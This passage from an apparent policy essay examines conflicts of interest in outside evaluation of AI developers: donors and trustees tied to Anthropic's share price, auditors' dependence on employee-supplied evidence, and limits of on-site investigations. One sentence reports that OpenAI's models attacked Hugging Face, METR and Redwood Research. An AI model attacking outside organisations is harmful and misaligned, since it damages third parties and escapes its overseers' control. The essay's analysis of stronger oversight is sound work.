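An evaluator that takes no fees has to get its money elsewhere. Two of the largest funders of AI safety work, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. The company's staff may give more than either man once they fulfil their pledges. A nonprofit could therefore refuse every payment from Anthropic and still depend on the company's share price.

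The share price should have only a small direct effect on an evaluation group's funding. Suppose a group spends $10 million a year and receives $3 million of it from people whose wealth is mainly in Anthropic shares. If a harsh report cut the share price by 5% and these donors gave 5% less, the group would lose $150,000, or 1.5% of its budget. Losing the donors' goodwill would be much worse, since they could withdraw all $3 million. Donors who care about safety may want harsh reports, but they may also have worked on the models being evaluated or be friends with people who did.

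Anthropic's trustees can be in a similar position. Two named trustees, Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl, have led charities in global health, a cause that many effective altruist donors support. A trustee without shares could still hope that Anthropic's newly rich employees will fund her charity. Nothing suggests that this has influenced either of them, but a definition of "financially disinterested" based only on personal holdings would not cover such an interest.

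An evaluation group could reduce the problem by publishing its donors' names, limiting how much it accepts from people with large holdings in any developer, and keeping a year or two of spending in reserve. Routing gifts through a central fund would help more, if donors could not direct the money or withdraw it after a report they disliked. Most groups could not easily afford to refuse all money from AI, because few other people pay for this work.

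### Evidence from staff with shares

Employees produce much of the evidence that outside evaluators see. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the non-public evidence it received consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The reviewers could criticise the reasoning, but the people who wrote the documents and gave the answers generally owned shares.

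Brundage and colleagues rank audits in four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

Even an on-site investigation can leave wide gaps. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

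Employees may also say less than they know. Homewood and colleagues say one reason people hold back from reviewers is to keep a high income. They cite an experiment in which members of a group behaved dishonestly together when they shared the reward, and suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. An engineer might stay silent to protect the value of her colleagues' shares even if she had sold her own.

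Staff can be candid more easily in private interviews, which METR has asked developers to allow. Homewood and colleagues also recommend anonymous surveys and clearly explaining to staff what their confidentiality agreements let them disclose. Without that explanation, an honest employee may refuse to answer a question that her contract lets her answer.

Embedded evaluators can avoid some of this dependence by running tests themselves. They can also draw transcripts of a model's behaviour at random from the company's records, so that employees with shares can't choose which failures the evaluators see. Those employees still decide what the company records.
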